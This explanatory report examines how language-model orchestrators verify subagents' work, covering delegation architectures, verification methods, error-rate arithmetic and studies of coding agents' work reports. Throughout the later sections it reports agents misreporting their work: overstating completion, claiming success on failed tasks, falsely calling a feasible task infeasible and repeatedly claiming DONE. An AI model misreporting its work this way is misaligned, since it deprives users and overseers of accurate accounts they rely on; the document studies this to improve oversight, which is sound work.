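# Can a language-model orchestrator reliably check its subagents' work?

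## How one model directs and checks others

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it tools, such as a web search or a file editor, and running it in a loop in which the model chooses an action, reads the result and chooses the next action. For larger jobs, developers now often use several agents at once. One model, the orchestrator, divides the user's request, gives each part to another model instance, called a subagent, and combines the results. Developers also call the orchestrator a "lead agent", "root agent" or "coordinator".

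The orchestrator usually decides whether a subagent's work is good enough to use. If it decides well, a person can approve the final result after a short review. Otherwise, the person either repeats much of the work or passes on unnoticed errors.

### One cycle of delegated work

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), by Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives the example of a request to list every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The orchestrator splits the companies into groups and writes a brief, or set of instructions, for the subagent assigned to each group. A brief might name the companies, restrict the search to the firms' own filings, exclude former directors and specify a table with a source beside each name.

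The harness, the ordinary software in which the models run, then starts the subagents. Each has its own context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. The subagents search and read, mostly in parallel. When one finishes, it returns a work report (its account of what it did and found), an artifact (what it produced, here the table), or both.

The orchestrator can now accept the piece, send it back with a correction, redo it (itself or with a fresh subagent), or escalate to a person. Once it has accepted enough pieces, it assembles them and answers the user. Often the orchestrator accepts pieces without a separate step. It reads the reports, starts writing, and includes whatever it does not object to.

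### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's Research feature, which the company described in June 2025, runs this cycle in a commercial product. A lead agent analyses the query, makes a plan and saves it to external memory, because the system truncates the agent's context beyond 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). It then starts three to five subagents in parallel. Each runs its own searches, assesses the results and returns its findings. The lead agent combines these findings and can start more subagents if it decides it needs more research. Finally, a separate citation agent goes through the documents and the draft to find the source passage for each claim.

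The lead agent mainly decides whether there is enough material. Anthropic describes no step in which the lead agent accepts or rejects an individual finding, and the citation pass identifies the source of a claim without assessing whether that source is reliable. Human testers found that early versions of the system consistently chose content farms, pages written to rank high in search engines, over academic papers and personal blogs that ranked lower. A lead agent that reads tidy findings has little reason to object to them. Anthropic responded by adding guidance on source quality to the prompts, which changed how the agents worked but not how their findings were checked.

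Anthropic's early lead agents also wrote briefs that were too vague, some as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". Given that brief, one subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. All three followed their instructions, so checking each result against its brief would probably not have caught the problem. Anthropic concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries.

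On Anthropic's internal research evaluation, a system with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Anthropic gives no underlying scores, so this could be a rise from 20 to 38 or from 50 to 95. The system also used far more computation. Agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many, which is nearly four times as many as a single agent. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use by itself explained 80% of the variance in performance. Much of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from searching more. The figure also doesn't measure how many bad findings the lead agent caught.

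### Deployment in late 2026

By March 2026, subagents were a common feature of coding agents from several developers (Willison, 2026). They have since become available to people who don't write code. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT at its Ultra setting gives suitable work to subagents without being asked, while at lower settings the user has to ask for them.

Programmers get finer control. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* guide for the Responses API, the company's interface for building on its models, lists six actions for the root agent, including starting a subagent, assigning it more work, waiting for it and interrupting it. By default, three subagents can be active at once, and subagents can start their own subagents with no fixed limit on depth. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* limits the company's hosted agents to one level of delegation and 25 subagent threads at a time. A thread stays open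 after the subagent has reported, so the orchestrator can ask it a follow-up question and the subagent still has its whole earlier conversation. In the 2025 research system, the lead agent could not send questions to a subagent while it was running and simply waited.

Developers have also begun to limit delegation. GitHub found that some subagents in Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent, repeated searches or followed outdated file paths while the main agent waited, so it retuned the tool to keep narrow tasks with the main agent. In a test on live traffic, tool failures per session fell by 23%. GitHub reports no loss of quality but does not say how it measured quality. Claude Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier Claude models, so Anthropic added an instruction to the standard prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, that this model should use subagents only on request.

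A more consequential change is to move the plan out of the model and into a program. In what Anthropic calls a dynamic workflow, Claude writes a program that starts the subagents, passes results between them and controls what runs next. Intermediate results stay in the program's variables, and only the final answer enters the orchestrator's context. One run can use up to 1,000 agents, 16 at a time by default. The user cannot give input during a run, so Anthropic advises anyone who wants to sign off between stages to run each stage as a separate workflow. Any checking within a run must be written into the program from the start.

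The orchestrator can be weaker than the models it directs. Anthropic's sample configurations put an Opus model in charge of cheaper Haiku ones, but Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a customer's writing product in which Haiku takes the requests and Opus writes the drafts.

### Why separate contexts help, and what they hide

Models work less reliably when their context fills with clutter. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, this clutter is usually exploration notes, test logs and command output, which bury the requirements and decisions that the main conversation is meant to hold. A subagent takes that material into its own context window, which can keep a lot of text out of the main conversation. In an Anthropic walkthrough relayed by OCDevel, a programming podcast, a research subagent read about 6,100 tokens of files and returned 420. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination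 patterns* describes the resulting hierarchy as a team lead who plans and delegates while others report back.

The orchestrator sees only those 420 tokens, which are the subagent's own account of the 6,100 rather than a sample of them. Anthropic confirms that in its toolkit for building agents, intermediate tool calls and results stay inside the subagent and only its final message returns. An ordinary subagent also starts without the orchestrator's conversation, so its only information about the task is the brief. A variant called a fork starts with a copy of the conversation so far, but it too returns only its final message.

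The harness keeps an execution record, the log of a subagent's actions, tool calls and tool outputs. Claude Code stores it in separate files. OpenAI's newer Agents API lets developers look up each subagent's history afterwards, according to its *Multi-agent* page. But an orchestrator that read every record in full would fill its own context window with the detail that delegation was meant to keep out, and the developer would pay for the tokens twice. Developers avoid this. The example prompt in Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* tells the subagents to return a summary of each part, "not the full file contents". So the orchestrator usually judges a subagent's work from the subagent's own report, without seeing the work itself.

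### Four things that go by the name of checking

The easiest check, and the default, is to read the subagent's report. Anthropic says that the agent in charge in its hosted product "reads what each subagent reports". Reading can expose a contradiction, an obvious gap or an answer to the wrong question, but not a plausible error or an omission that leaves no obvious gap. Subagents also sometimes report work they have not done. Harnesses help a little. When a subagent runs out of its allotted turns, Claude Code marks the output as partial, so the orchestrator knows that the run is unfinished. OpenAI warns developers that a completed "wait" action does not mean that the subagent finished its task.

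Inspecting the artifact means opening the file, table or code itself. This is easy in many systems because the orchestrator and subagents share a file system. Anthropic recommends that subagents save their output there and pass back only a reference, so that content doesn't degrade with each retelling. An orchestrator that opens the file can notice that a table has 35 rows instead of the promised 50. But it isn't required to open the file, and if it does, it still has to judge for itself whether the rows are correct.

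A test is an external check because its result depends on neither the worker's opinion nor the orchestrator's. One sample workflow from Anthropic runs a type checker, a program that finds mismatched kinds of data in code, and has agents fix the errors until the check passes or two rounds bring no progress. A test can catch only the kinds of errors it checks for. For example, the same workflows can reject a subagent's output if it doesn't fit a set format, but a correctly formatted list of the wrong directors would pass.

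The fourth method is to ask a separate subagent to review the work because, according to Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026), Claude tends to prefer its own findings when asked to judge them, and in long tasks it may declare the job done after, say, 35 of 50 items. A reviewer with a fresh context has not followed the worker's reasoning, so it has less reason to favor the worker's findings. For example, Tuggle and Chan (2026), in *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, use verifier and skeptic subagents to check the claims in a draft investor update. For contract review, Anthropic suggests an instruction to have a second agent check every contract, including those where the first found nothing, and to have any failed work redone and reviewed again.

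In a related Anthropic feature, a separate grader scores each attempt against written criteria and sends it back with corrections. Anthropic reports that this raised task success by up to 10 percentage points over ordinary prompting, but the figure comes from the company's own tests, which measured finished tasks rather than errors caught. Anthropic also warns that teams who build a review loop without defining what verification means get "the illusion of quality control", and that a reviewer may miss faults where judging the work is as hard as doing it. For loops that stall, it suggests capping the number of attempts, then escalating to a person or returning the best attempt with caveats.

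The orchestrator also receives a reviewer's verdict as a report, so there has to be a way to notice if the reviewer crashed or skipped half the items. In Anthropic's built-in research workflow, the final report labels as unverified any claim that the verifiers could not check. However, the last line of Anthropic's sample script for finding missing login checks in website code drops the entry of any agent that failed, so the results give no sign that a file went unaudited.

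### What a reliable check would achieve

A subagent's result is faulty if it fails the purpose of the task, even if it fits the brief. A check's catch rate is the share of faulty results it rejects, whether the orchestrator then sends them back, redoes them or escalates. Its false alarm rate is the share of correct results it rejects. An escaped error is a faulty result that the check accepts, and the residual error rate is the share of accepted results that are faulty.

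Suppose that subagents return 100 results, of which 20 are faulty:

| | Check accepts | Check rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 80 correct results | 72 | 8 |
| 20 faulty results | 5 | 15 |

The catch rate is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and the false alarm rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%. The five missed errors are among the 77 accepted results, so the residual error rate is about 6.5%. This rate depends on both the quality of the subagents' work and the check. The next section derives the formula.

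An orchestrator checks reliably if it has a high catch rate and a tolerable false alarm rate. The false alarm rate matters because a check that rejects everything catches every fault but accepts no work. How high a rate is tolerable depends on how much effort it takes to redo a part, since each false alarm causes correct work to be redone.

The person who signs off the result cares most about the residual error rate. In human re-verification, a person rechecks work that the orchestrator has accepted. It is minimal when the person rechecks only a small share of that work and the residual error rate still stays within a stated limit. The system in the table does not meet this standard if the limit is 2%. That limit allows at most one wrong result among the 77 accepted, so the person would have to find and correct four of the five escaped errors. A random tenth of the accepted work would contain,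 on average, about half an escaped error.

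## How accurate a check has to be

Let p be the share of the subagents' results that are faulty, c the check's catch rate and a its false alarm rate. Of 100 results, 100p are faulty, and the check accepts a fraction 1 − c of those. The other 100(1 − p) are correct, and it accepts a fraction 1 − a of them. The residual error rate r is therefore:

r = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

When c = a, the factors 1 − c and 1 − a cancel, so r = p. For example, an orchestrator that rejects 60% of both the faulty and the correct results discards most of the work but leaves the error rate unchanged, just as rejecting 60% at random would. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Balanced Accuracy* that automated graders be judged by Youden's J, which here equals c − a. A J of zero means that the grader does no better than guessing. When J is negative, the accepted work has a higher error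 rate than the unchecked work.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that an accepted result is faulty are the original odds, p to 1 − p, multiplied by (1 − c)/(1 − a). When false alarms are rare, the denominator is close to 1, so the odds are roughly proportional to 1 − c, the share of faults that the check misses. Raising the catch rate from 60% to 80% halves the odds, and so does raising it from 90% to 95%.

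### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, an orchestrator hands out 100 subtasks, the subagents get 15 of them wrong, and the orchestrator sets aside any work its check rejects. The check has a false alarm rate of 10%, so it accepts 76.5 of the 85 correct results on average. If it catches 60% of the faulty results, it accepts the other 6, so 6 of the 82.5 accepted results are wrong, or 7.3%. If it catches 95%, 0.75 of 77.25 are wrong, or about 1%.

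| Catch rate | Faulty results among those accepted | Residual error rate | Chance that 20 accepted results are all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 15 of 100 | 15% | 4% |
| 60% | 6 of 82.5 | 7.3% | 22% |
| 80% | 3 of 79.5 | 3.8% | 46% |
| 90% | 1.5 of 78 | 1.9% | 68% |
| 95% | 0.75 of 77.25 | 1.0% | 82% |

The last column is for a final product that draws on 20 accepted results and fails if any of them is wrong. If errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is (1 − r)^20. A residual error rate of 7.3% might be tolerable in a list of search results, but it would make this product fail about four times in five.

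*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same arithmetic to calculate how long a task can get before the chance of success falls to a given level. For a 50% chance of success, the product in the example can depend on up to 4 results with no check, 9 with a 60% catch rate and 71 with a 95% catch rate. A small gain in accuracy therefore adds the most to the possible length of a task when accuracy is already high.

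A catch rate near 60% is not an unfair assumption. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors made by automated checkers, cite a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. With 15% of the work faulty, those rates would leave a residual error rate of 6.6%. (Judging longer pieces of finished work is a harder problem, which a later section covers.)

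A check can also achieve a low residual error rate by rejecting a lot of good work. Another model in the survey accepted only 2.0% of the answers its testers had corrupted to make them wrong, but it rejected 39.2% of right answers. In the example, it would reduce the residual error rate to 0.6%, within a 1% limit, but discard 33 of the 85 correct results.

Rearranging the formula gives the catch rate needed to stay within a chosen limit R:

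c = 1 − (1 − a) × [(1 − p)/p] × [R/(1 − R)]

If at most 1% of accepted work may be faulty and the check wrongly rejects 10% of sound work, the check must catch about 83% of faults when 5% of the subagents' work is faulty, 95% when 15% is, and 98% when 30% is. Better subagents therefore make the orchestrator's job easier, provided the check still catches the same share of their mistakes.

A checker's catch rate may fall as the subagents improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker, working without reference answers, whose catch rate fell from 68% to 17% as the model it was checking got stronger. If this happened in the example while the subagents' error rate fell from 15% to 5%, the residual error rate would fall only from 5.9% to 4.6%. The person signing off would benefit little from the subagents' threefold improvement.

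### Why overall accuracy can mislead

A developer choosing a model to do the checking might compare overall accuracy, the share of accept-or-reject decisions that are right. In the example, the check with a 60% catch rate gets 85.5 of 100 decisions right, by rejecting 9 faulty results and accepting 76.5 correct ones. An orchestrator that accepts everything gets 85 right. The check appears nearly worthless on accuracy alone, although it removes more than half of the faults.

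When errors are rarer, accepting everything can be more accurate than checking. If 5% of the work is faulty, accepting all of it is 95% accurate. A check that catches 95% of faults but wrongly flags 10% of correct results is only 90% accurate, because its false alarms outnumber the faults it catches.

Collot and colleagues describe a real case in which two graders checked 1,000 model responses for safety violations, which 83 of the responses contained. Grader A caught 76% of the violations and grader B caught 57%, but B was more accurate overall, at 90% to A's 85%, because it raised fewer false alarms. A grader that passed every response would have been more accurate than either, at 91.7%. By the residual error formula, 2.5% of the responses that A passed contain violations, compared with 4.1% for B.

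Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of correct results accepted, on which A scores higher than B. This measure is a better default, but the choice of grader also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. A caught 16 more violations than B but raised 64 more false alarms, so B is still the better choice if a false alarm is more than a quarter as harmful as a missed violation.

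*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure closer to what an orchestrator's user needs. "Verifier gain" is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right, or p − r in the notation used here. In the example, the gain is 7.7 percentage points at a 60% catch rate and 14 points at 95%. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and concluded that a checker's accuracy does not reliably predict how much it improves the final answers.

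### How much a person has to recheck

Suppose the person who signs off wants at most a fraction R = 1% of the accepted results to be wrong. They recheck a fraction f of the accepted results, chosen at random, and find and correct every fault in them. This lowers the error rate from r to r(1 − f), so f must be at least 1 − R/r.

At a catch rate of 60%, f is 1 − 1/7.27, or about 86%, so the person rechecks 71 of the 82.5 accepted results. Without any orchestrator check, they would recheck 93 of 100. The check therefore saves about a quarter of the work, partly because it leaves fewer accepted results to look at. At a catch rate of 95%, the residual error rate is just under 1%, so on average the person doesn't need to recheck anything.

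Most of that saving comes at high catch rates. Raising the catch rate from 60% to 80% halves the number of escaped errors, but the person still has to recheck 74% of what the orchestrator accepts. At 90%, they recheck 48%. The limit on wrong results matters as much as the catch rate. If the person could accept 5% wrong results, they would recheck only 31% at the 60% catch rate. They could also recheck less if they knew which results were most likely to be wrong, because when they pick results at random, they spend most of their time on correct work.

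### What the example leaves out

The first thing the example leaves out is repair. At a catch rate of 60%, it sets aside 17.5 results, including 8.5 correct ones, but a real orchestrator would usually have all 17.5 redone. Suppose each of these subtasks is redone until a result passes the same check, and each new attempt has the same 15% chance of being faulty. All 100 subtasks then end with an accepted result, but 7.3% of the results are still wrong.

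*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that more computation can't raise this ceiling, because every retry gives a faulty result another chance to pass. In its experiments, older models wrote short programs, which were checked with unit tests (small automatic tests of the code). Problems that took many attempts tended to be the hard ones, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong anyway. The residual error rate after retrying can therefore be higher than the simple formula predicts.

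Skipping the second check also raises the error rate. At a catch rate of 95%, the orchestrator rejects 22.75 results. If it has them redone once and accepts the new versions without checking them, about 3.4 of those are faulty, and the overall error rate is 4.2% instead of 1%.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person who delegates work to an AI system, checks it and redoes whatever they find to be wrong. The redone work can also be wrong, so the chance of success is (1 − p) + p × c × w, where w is the chance that the person's own attempt succeeds. In one illustration, the AI is right 65% of the time and the person 75%. Even if that person detected every error, only 91% of the tasks would succeed. The model leaves out false alarms, which would make the person redo correct work and possibly get it wrong.

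The example also counts every error equally. A misspelled name and a wrong payment amount each add one to the total, so the residual error rate doesn't show which kind the check missed. Stroebl and colleagues accounted for the harm done by wrong programs by giving one point for each correct program accepted and subtracting between 0 and 8 points for each wrong one accepted.

On that scale, if a wrong result loses one point, the check with a 60% catch rate scores 70.5 and accepting everything scores 70. The benefit of the check barely outweighs the loss of the correct work it rejects, even before counting the resources needed to run it. If a wrong result loses 8 points, the check scores 28.5 and accepting everything scores −35. Even a mediocre check is well worth having in that case, though raising its catch rate to 95% would bring the score to 70.5.

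The figures for 20 results also assume that errors are independent, and in practice they often aren't. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on sequences of up to 20 linked subtasks in simulated business software. Multiplying the models' success rates on the separate subtasks predicted that 41.4% of the 20-subtask runs would succeed, but 74.4% did. Wan and colleagues suggest two reasons. The grading of a full run did not recheck every intermediate step, and a model that did well on the early subtasks in a simulated system tended to do well on the later ones too. Because of the grading difference, the assumption of independence does not explain the whole gap.

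*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats multiplying per-step success rates as only a baseline, since agents can recover from mistakes and one mistake can make the next more likely. It cites a coding agent whose file edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Some of that drop may be because the failed edits were on harder files. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, warns that errors are not necessarily less damaging when they don't compound steadily, because runs tend either to go fine or to derail badly, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

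If each of the 20 results has the same residual error rate r, the chance that all are right is between 1 − 20r (or zero, if that is negative) and 1 − r, whatever the pattern of errors. It is highest when the errors all fall in the same jobs and lowest when they are spread over as many jobs as possible. The range is 0 to 93% at a catch rate of 60%, and 81% to 99% at a catch rate of 95%. So the case for a very good check does not depend on errors being independent, but the 22% figure for the weaker check could be far off in either direction. These limits no longer apply if subagents build on an earlier faulty result and their own error rate rises.

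The example also assumes that the person rechecking the work finds every fault. If they find only a share h of the faults in what they recheck, the fraction they must recheck rises to (1 − R/r)/h. At the 60% catch rate, someone who finds 90% of the faults has to recheck 96% of the accepted work. Someone who finds fewer than 86% cannot reach the 1% limit even by rechecking all of it.

*READY or Not* (2026) finds the same limit in an evaluation of agents on clinical tasks. No amount of human review can raise reliability above 90% under the paper's assumption about how often that review succeeds. A reviewer's confidence also doesn't show that they have found the faults. Wang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure.

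A human reviewer's catch rate may also fall as the orchestrator's rises. Research cited in *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper on the limits of human review, found that when errors are rare, reviewers check less and miss a disproportionate share of them. At the 95% catch rate, only about one accepted result in 103 is faulty, so a reviewer would see long runs of good work between faults. Naito also points out that undetected errors increase with the volume of work even when the error rate stays the same. An orchestrator that exactly meets the 1% limit still passes on about 100 wrong results in every 10,000 it accepts.

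## What subagents report about their own work

An orchestrator can reach a high catch rate only if it sees evidence of the faults. Usually it has little more than the subagent's work report. It can also open the artifact, but a code file doesn't show which tests the subagent ran, on which version, or what it left out. For those details, the orchestrator has to trust the report or check the execution record.

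*RobotUse* (2026) describes a robot-control system in which the main agent gives a subagent one subgoal at a time. The subagent returns when it has reached the subgoal or when the subgoal needs rethinking. Its report is fairly complete, covering the outcome, the reason for it, any revisions and any unresolved issues, and it includes a current image of the scene. The image is valuable because it isn't the subagent's own description, so the main agent can check that description against it. Text reports on coding or research tasks often include nothing similar.

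### What a summary leaves out

Even a careful summary loses information. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), agents worked one after another in the same test worlds, each leaving notes for the next. On the ten worlds where each model lost the most at these handoffs, a fresh agent with the complete record of earlier work did about as well as the agent that had done the work, so the loss came from shortening the record rather than from changing the agent.

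When the writer had the full record but had to fit what it knew into 300 characters, about three sentences, the next agent scored 0.72 to 0.92 marks lower. When each writer had only the previous note and its own experience, the repeated rewriting lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score by another 1.82 marks (70% of its total loss) and GPT-6 Astra's by another 1.08 marks (82%).

A subagent that finishes within one context window summarizes its work only once, in its final report, which is usually longer than 300 characters. When a subagent's context fills up on a long task, the harness may replace the earlier steps with a summary, so the final report is partly a summary of a summary. If subagents start their own subagents, as OpenAI allows, each level rewrites the reports it receives from the level below.

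*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) measured how summaries change what an agent does next by sampling 24 possible next actions under each version of the agent's context. The divergence was 0.149 when the agent kept the latest stretch of raw history, 0.233 when that stretch was summarised, and 0.289 when the agent had no access to it. On this measure, summarising the material was closer to leaving it out than to keeping it. Agents working from a summary also more often continued when they should have stopped. The cause could be missing information, a distorted account of progress or poor use of what the summary kept, and the experiments do not fully separate these. The agents read summaries of their own work, so the effect on an orchestrator reading a subagent's summary may differ.

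### Unfaithful claims in real work reports

A report can also contain claims that the record doesn't support. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied such claims in SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. They call a report unfaithful if it makes a false or unsupported claim about the agent's own actions or results. For example, one agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist before the program queried them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code had discarded every database command because each one began with a comment.

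*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions, labelled 1,221 passages as inaccurate self-reporting. From these, Yang and colleagues kept the cases in which a developer challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. This left 395 claims, and 339 of them had complete enough records to classify.

| Category | Subtype | Claims | Example |
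|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success: 235 (69.3%) | Overstated completeness | 110 | Agent reported all changes in place, but some of the page's controls were unchanged |
| | Overstated handling of conditions | 71 | Agent raised a search limit to 20,000, but the interface still requested 100 results |
| | Intermediate result treated as proof that something works | 56 | A plugin started in a test with a simulated client, then hung in real use |
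| Misreported observations: 45 (13.3%) | Wrong quantity | 11 | Agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10 |
| | Wrong account of an action | 13 | Agent listed a button among those it had given a tooltip, but had only imported the code for one |
| | Wrong account of a check's result | 21 | Agent reported "All clean" from output that showed only that a check had run |
| Faulty technical explanations: 42 (12.4%) | Unsupported cause | 25 | Agent blamed one audio component for silence without isolating it |
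| | Incorrect technical rule | 17 | Agent claimed that a tool prints no completion message in a trial run, but it does |
| Misattributed evidence: 28 (8.3%) | Wrong source | 3 | Agent traced a piece of web page code to the wrong component |
| | Wrong object | 13 | Agent edited a settings list and reported a change to a different part of the interface |
| | Wrong version or state | 12 | Agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" when the healthy version was an older one |

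A claim can have more than one label, so the counts add up to more than 339.

Many of these reports described real work. In one case of overstated completeness, a developer wanted an agent to update a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the online repository and reported "Done." However, the pull request was not updated, because it drew on a branch in the contributor's own copy of the project and the agent had pushed to a new branch in the main one.

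The developer noticed the problem because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried again under the branch name it expected, which changed nothing, and then found that it had been using the wrong repository. It pushed the merge to the contributor's copy and confirmed that the pull request now pointed to it. An orchestrator reading the original report would have learned of a real merge and 225 passing tests. Reading the code would probably not have helped, because the problem was where the agent had delivered it, so the orchestrator would have had to look at the pull request.

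The category percentages depend on which errors developers notice and agents acknowledge. Developers can notice a broken feature more easily than a wrong explanation of why a feature works, so the true share of overstated success may be somewhat lower than 69.3%.

To estimate how common unfaithful claims are, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions and took one report from each where they could. Of the 435 work reports in the sample, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained two or more. This figure doesn't depend on developers noticing the errors. It may be too low, because claims that could not be settled from the records did not count as unfaithful. Not all of the errors were serious. The sessions also come from public projects whose developers had opted into logging, so other settings could have quite different rates.

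When developers challenged a claim, resolving the dispute took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at 3 turns and 5.57 minutes, because a few cases took much longer than the rest. The recorded time excludes the time developers spent thinking and typing.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* also found that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of problems between February 2025 and April 2026. But the number of problems per user turn fell over the same period, so the growing share doesn't show that inaccurate reports became more frequent.

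All of these reports were written for developers. Yang and colleagues didn't study subagents' reports to orchestrators, which they leave for future work, so applying their figures to those reports is an inference. It's a reasonable inference because the same kinds of models write both, but the rate could be higher or lower. A subagent with a narrow brief has less to overstate, but an orchestrator that doesn't use the finished software misses the failures that alerted many of these developers. If the 37.24% rate did carry over and errors in different reports were independent, an orchestrator with five subagents would receive at least one unfaithful claim about 90% of the time.

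The orchestrator can also introduce an error when it passes on a finding. In the audio case in the table, a subagent suggested that a component *might* not be receiving sound. In its final report to the developer, the orchestrator presented this possibility as the established cause.

### How often a claim of success is false

When deciding whether to accept a result, an orchestrator most needs to know whether the subagent actually completed the task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims of success with the final state of the test environment in nearly 12,000 runs. In customer-service tasks where only the agent could act, agents claimed success in 45–48% of the runs they failed. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also act, they did so in 3% of failed runs, possibly because the customer could test the phone and find that it still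 didn't work. In AppWorld, a second set of tasks, coding agents that explicitly stated their status claimed success in 75.8% of failed runs.

Advani also asked language models to pick out the false successes. Their best score on the customer-service tasks was 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They tended to treat confident closing language as a sign of success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. An orchestrator that relies on a confident tone may make the same mistake as the language models.

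A mismatch between a claim and a benchmark score can also come from a grading error. To rule this out, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, reran each benchmark's grader on the output that the agent had saved. If the failure recurred and the agent's last message claimed success, they counted a confirmed false claim. This shows that the claim was false, not that the agent knew it. (Errors that a worker doesn't know about are the subject of the next section.)

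On 97 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, models made between 17 (Claude Opus 5) and 55 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) confirmed false claims. Sediqin and colleagues separated "hard" claims, which hid a concrete defect such as a missing file, from "soft" ones, in which the agent typically reported that all checks had passed although its own numbers fell short. Of Sonnet 4.6's 55 false claims, 29 were soft. An orchestrator with access to those numbers could catch such claims without redoing the work. Three newer models made fewer false claims on the same tasks: Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 4, Claude Opus 5.5 made 6 and Grok 4.7 made 13.

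Results from a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, can be used to calculate how far an orchestrator could rely on a subagent's claims of success. The last column below is calculated from the paper's counts, assuming that each model claimed success on every task it solved. If a model claimed success on fewer of those tasks, a larger share of its claims would be false.

| Model | Failed tasks, out of 64 | Failures reported as successes | Minimum share of success claims that are false |
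|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 5 (25%) | 10% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 24 | 14 (58%) | 26% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 35 | 11 (31%) | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34 | 16 (47%) | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51 | 32 (63%) | 71% |

If the orchestrator accepts whatever the subagent calls a success, its catch rate is the share of failures that the subagent admits, which is 75% for Opus 5.5 and 37% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column shows the lowest possible residual error rate. Even the best of these models would have an error rate about ten times the previous section's 1% limit. Fable 5.1 reported a much larger share of its failures as successes than GPT-6.1 Sol did, but it failed fewer tasks, so the two models' claims of success were about equally likely to be true.

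Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5, and GPT-6.1 Sol did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The confidence intervals overlap for the Opus pair but not for the GPT pair. The runs came from a public leaderboard, so differences in harness and settings may also have affected the results.

### Reported and actual status

False reports don't always overstate success. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, describe Reboot, a system whose agents spend days translating large programs from one programming language to another. After each attempt, the agent doing the work reports one of five statuses. The rest of the system sees the status but not whether it is true. Wang and colleagues list the situations that each status can conceal:

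| Reported status | Actual situation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| BLOCKED | Stuck | A bug needs major restructuring |
| | Not stuck | The agent is unwilling to do the work |
| | In a loop | The agent keeps reporting BLOCKED without progress |
| MORE_WORK | Making progress | More tests pass after each attempt |
| | Making no progress | The agent retries without changing anything important |
| | In a loop | The agent keeps reporting MORE_WORK without progress |
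| DONE | Done | All tests pass and the code review is clean |
| | Not done | Tests fail or test cases are missing |
| | In a loop | The agent ignores complaints and reports DONE again |
| INFEASIBLE | Infeasible | The new language has no safe equivalent, or the tests are wrong |
| | Feasible | Another approach exists |
| ERROR | The agent failed | It crashed, hung or returned garbled output |

The table lists possibilities without their frequencies. One worker in the project first reported, falsely, that removing all unsafe code from a program was infeasible. The user overruled it and suggested another approach. The worker later falsely reported DONE several times, although a reviewer kept pointing out that unsafe code remained.

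An orchestrator that checks only claims of success would have caught the false DONE reports but missed the false INFEASIBLE one. It would have abandoned a task that the worker could do, and the person signing off might never have learned that a solution existed. Reboot tests work that a worker calls DONE (covered in a later section), but it escalates every INFEASIBLE report. Over six translations totaling 291 hours of running time, its agents escalated 125 problems of all kinds. Another agent settled 96 of them and sent 29 to a person, who spent roughly five minutes on each.

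### Checking a report against the record

Where an execution record exists, a checker can compare the subagent's claims with it. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to do this, using GPT-6 Astra. It works as follows:

1. It receives the complete report and the record of the conversation and tool calls before it. It doesn't see anything that happened afterwards, such as a developer's complaint.
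2. It picks out the claims that the record could confirm or contradict.
3. It compares each claim with the relevant part of the record. The four categories of unfaithful claim guide this step. For a claim of completion, for example, it considers how much of the required work the evidence covers. For a test result, it considers whether the test ran on the version named in the report.
4. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives the passage, the evidence and its reasons.

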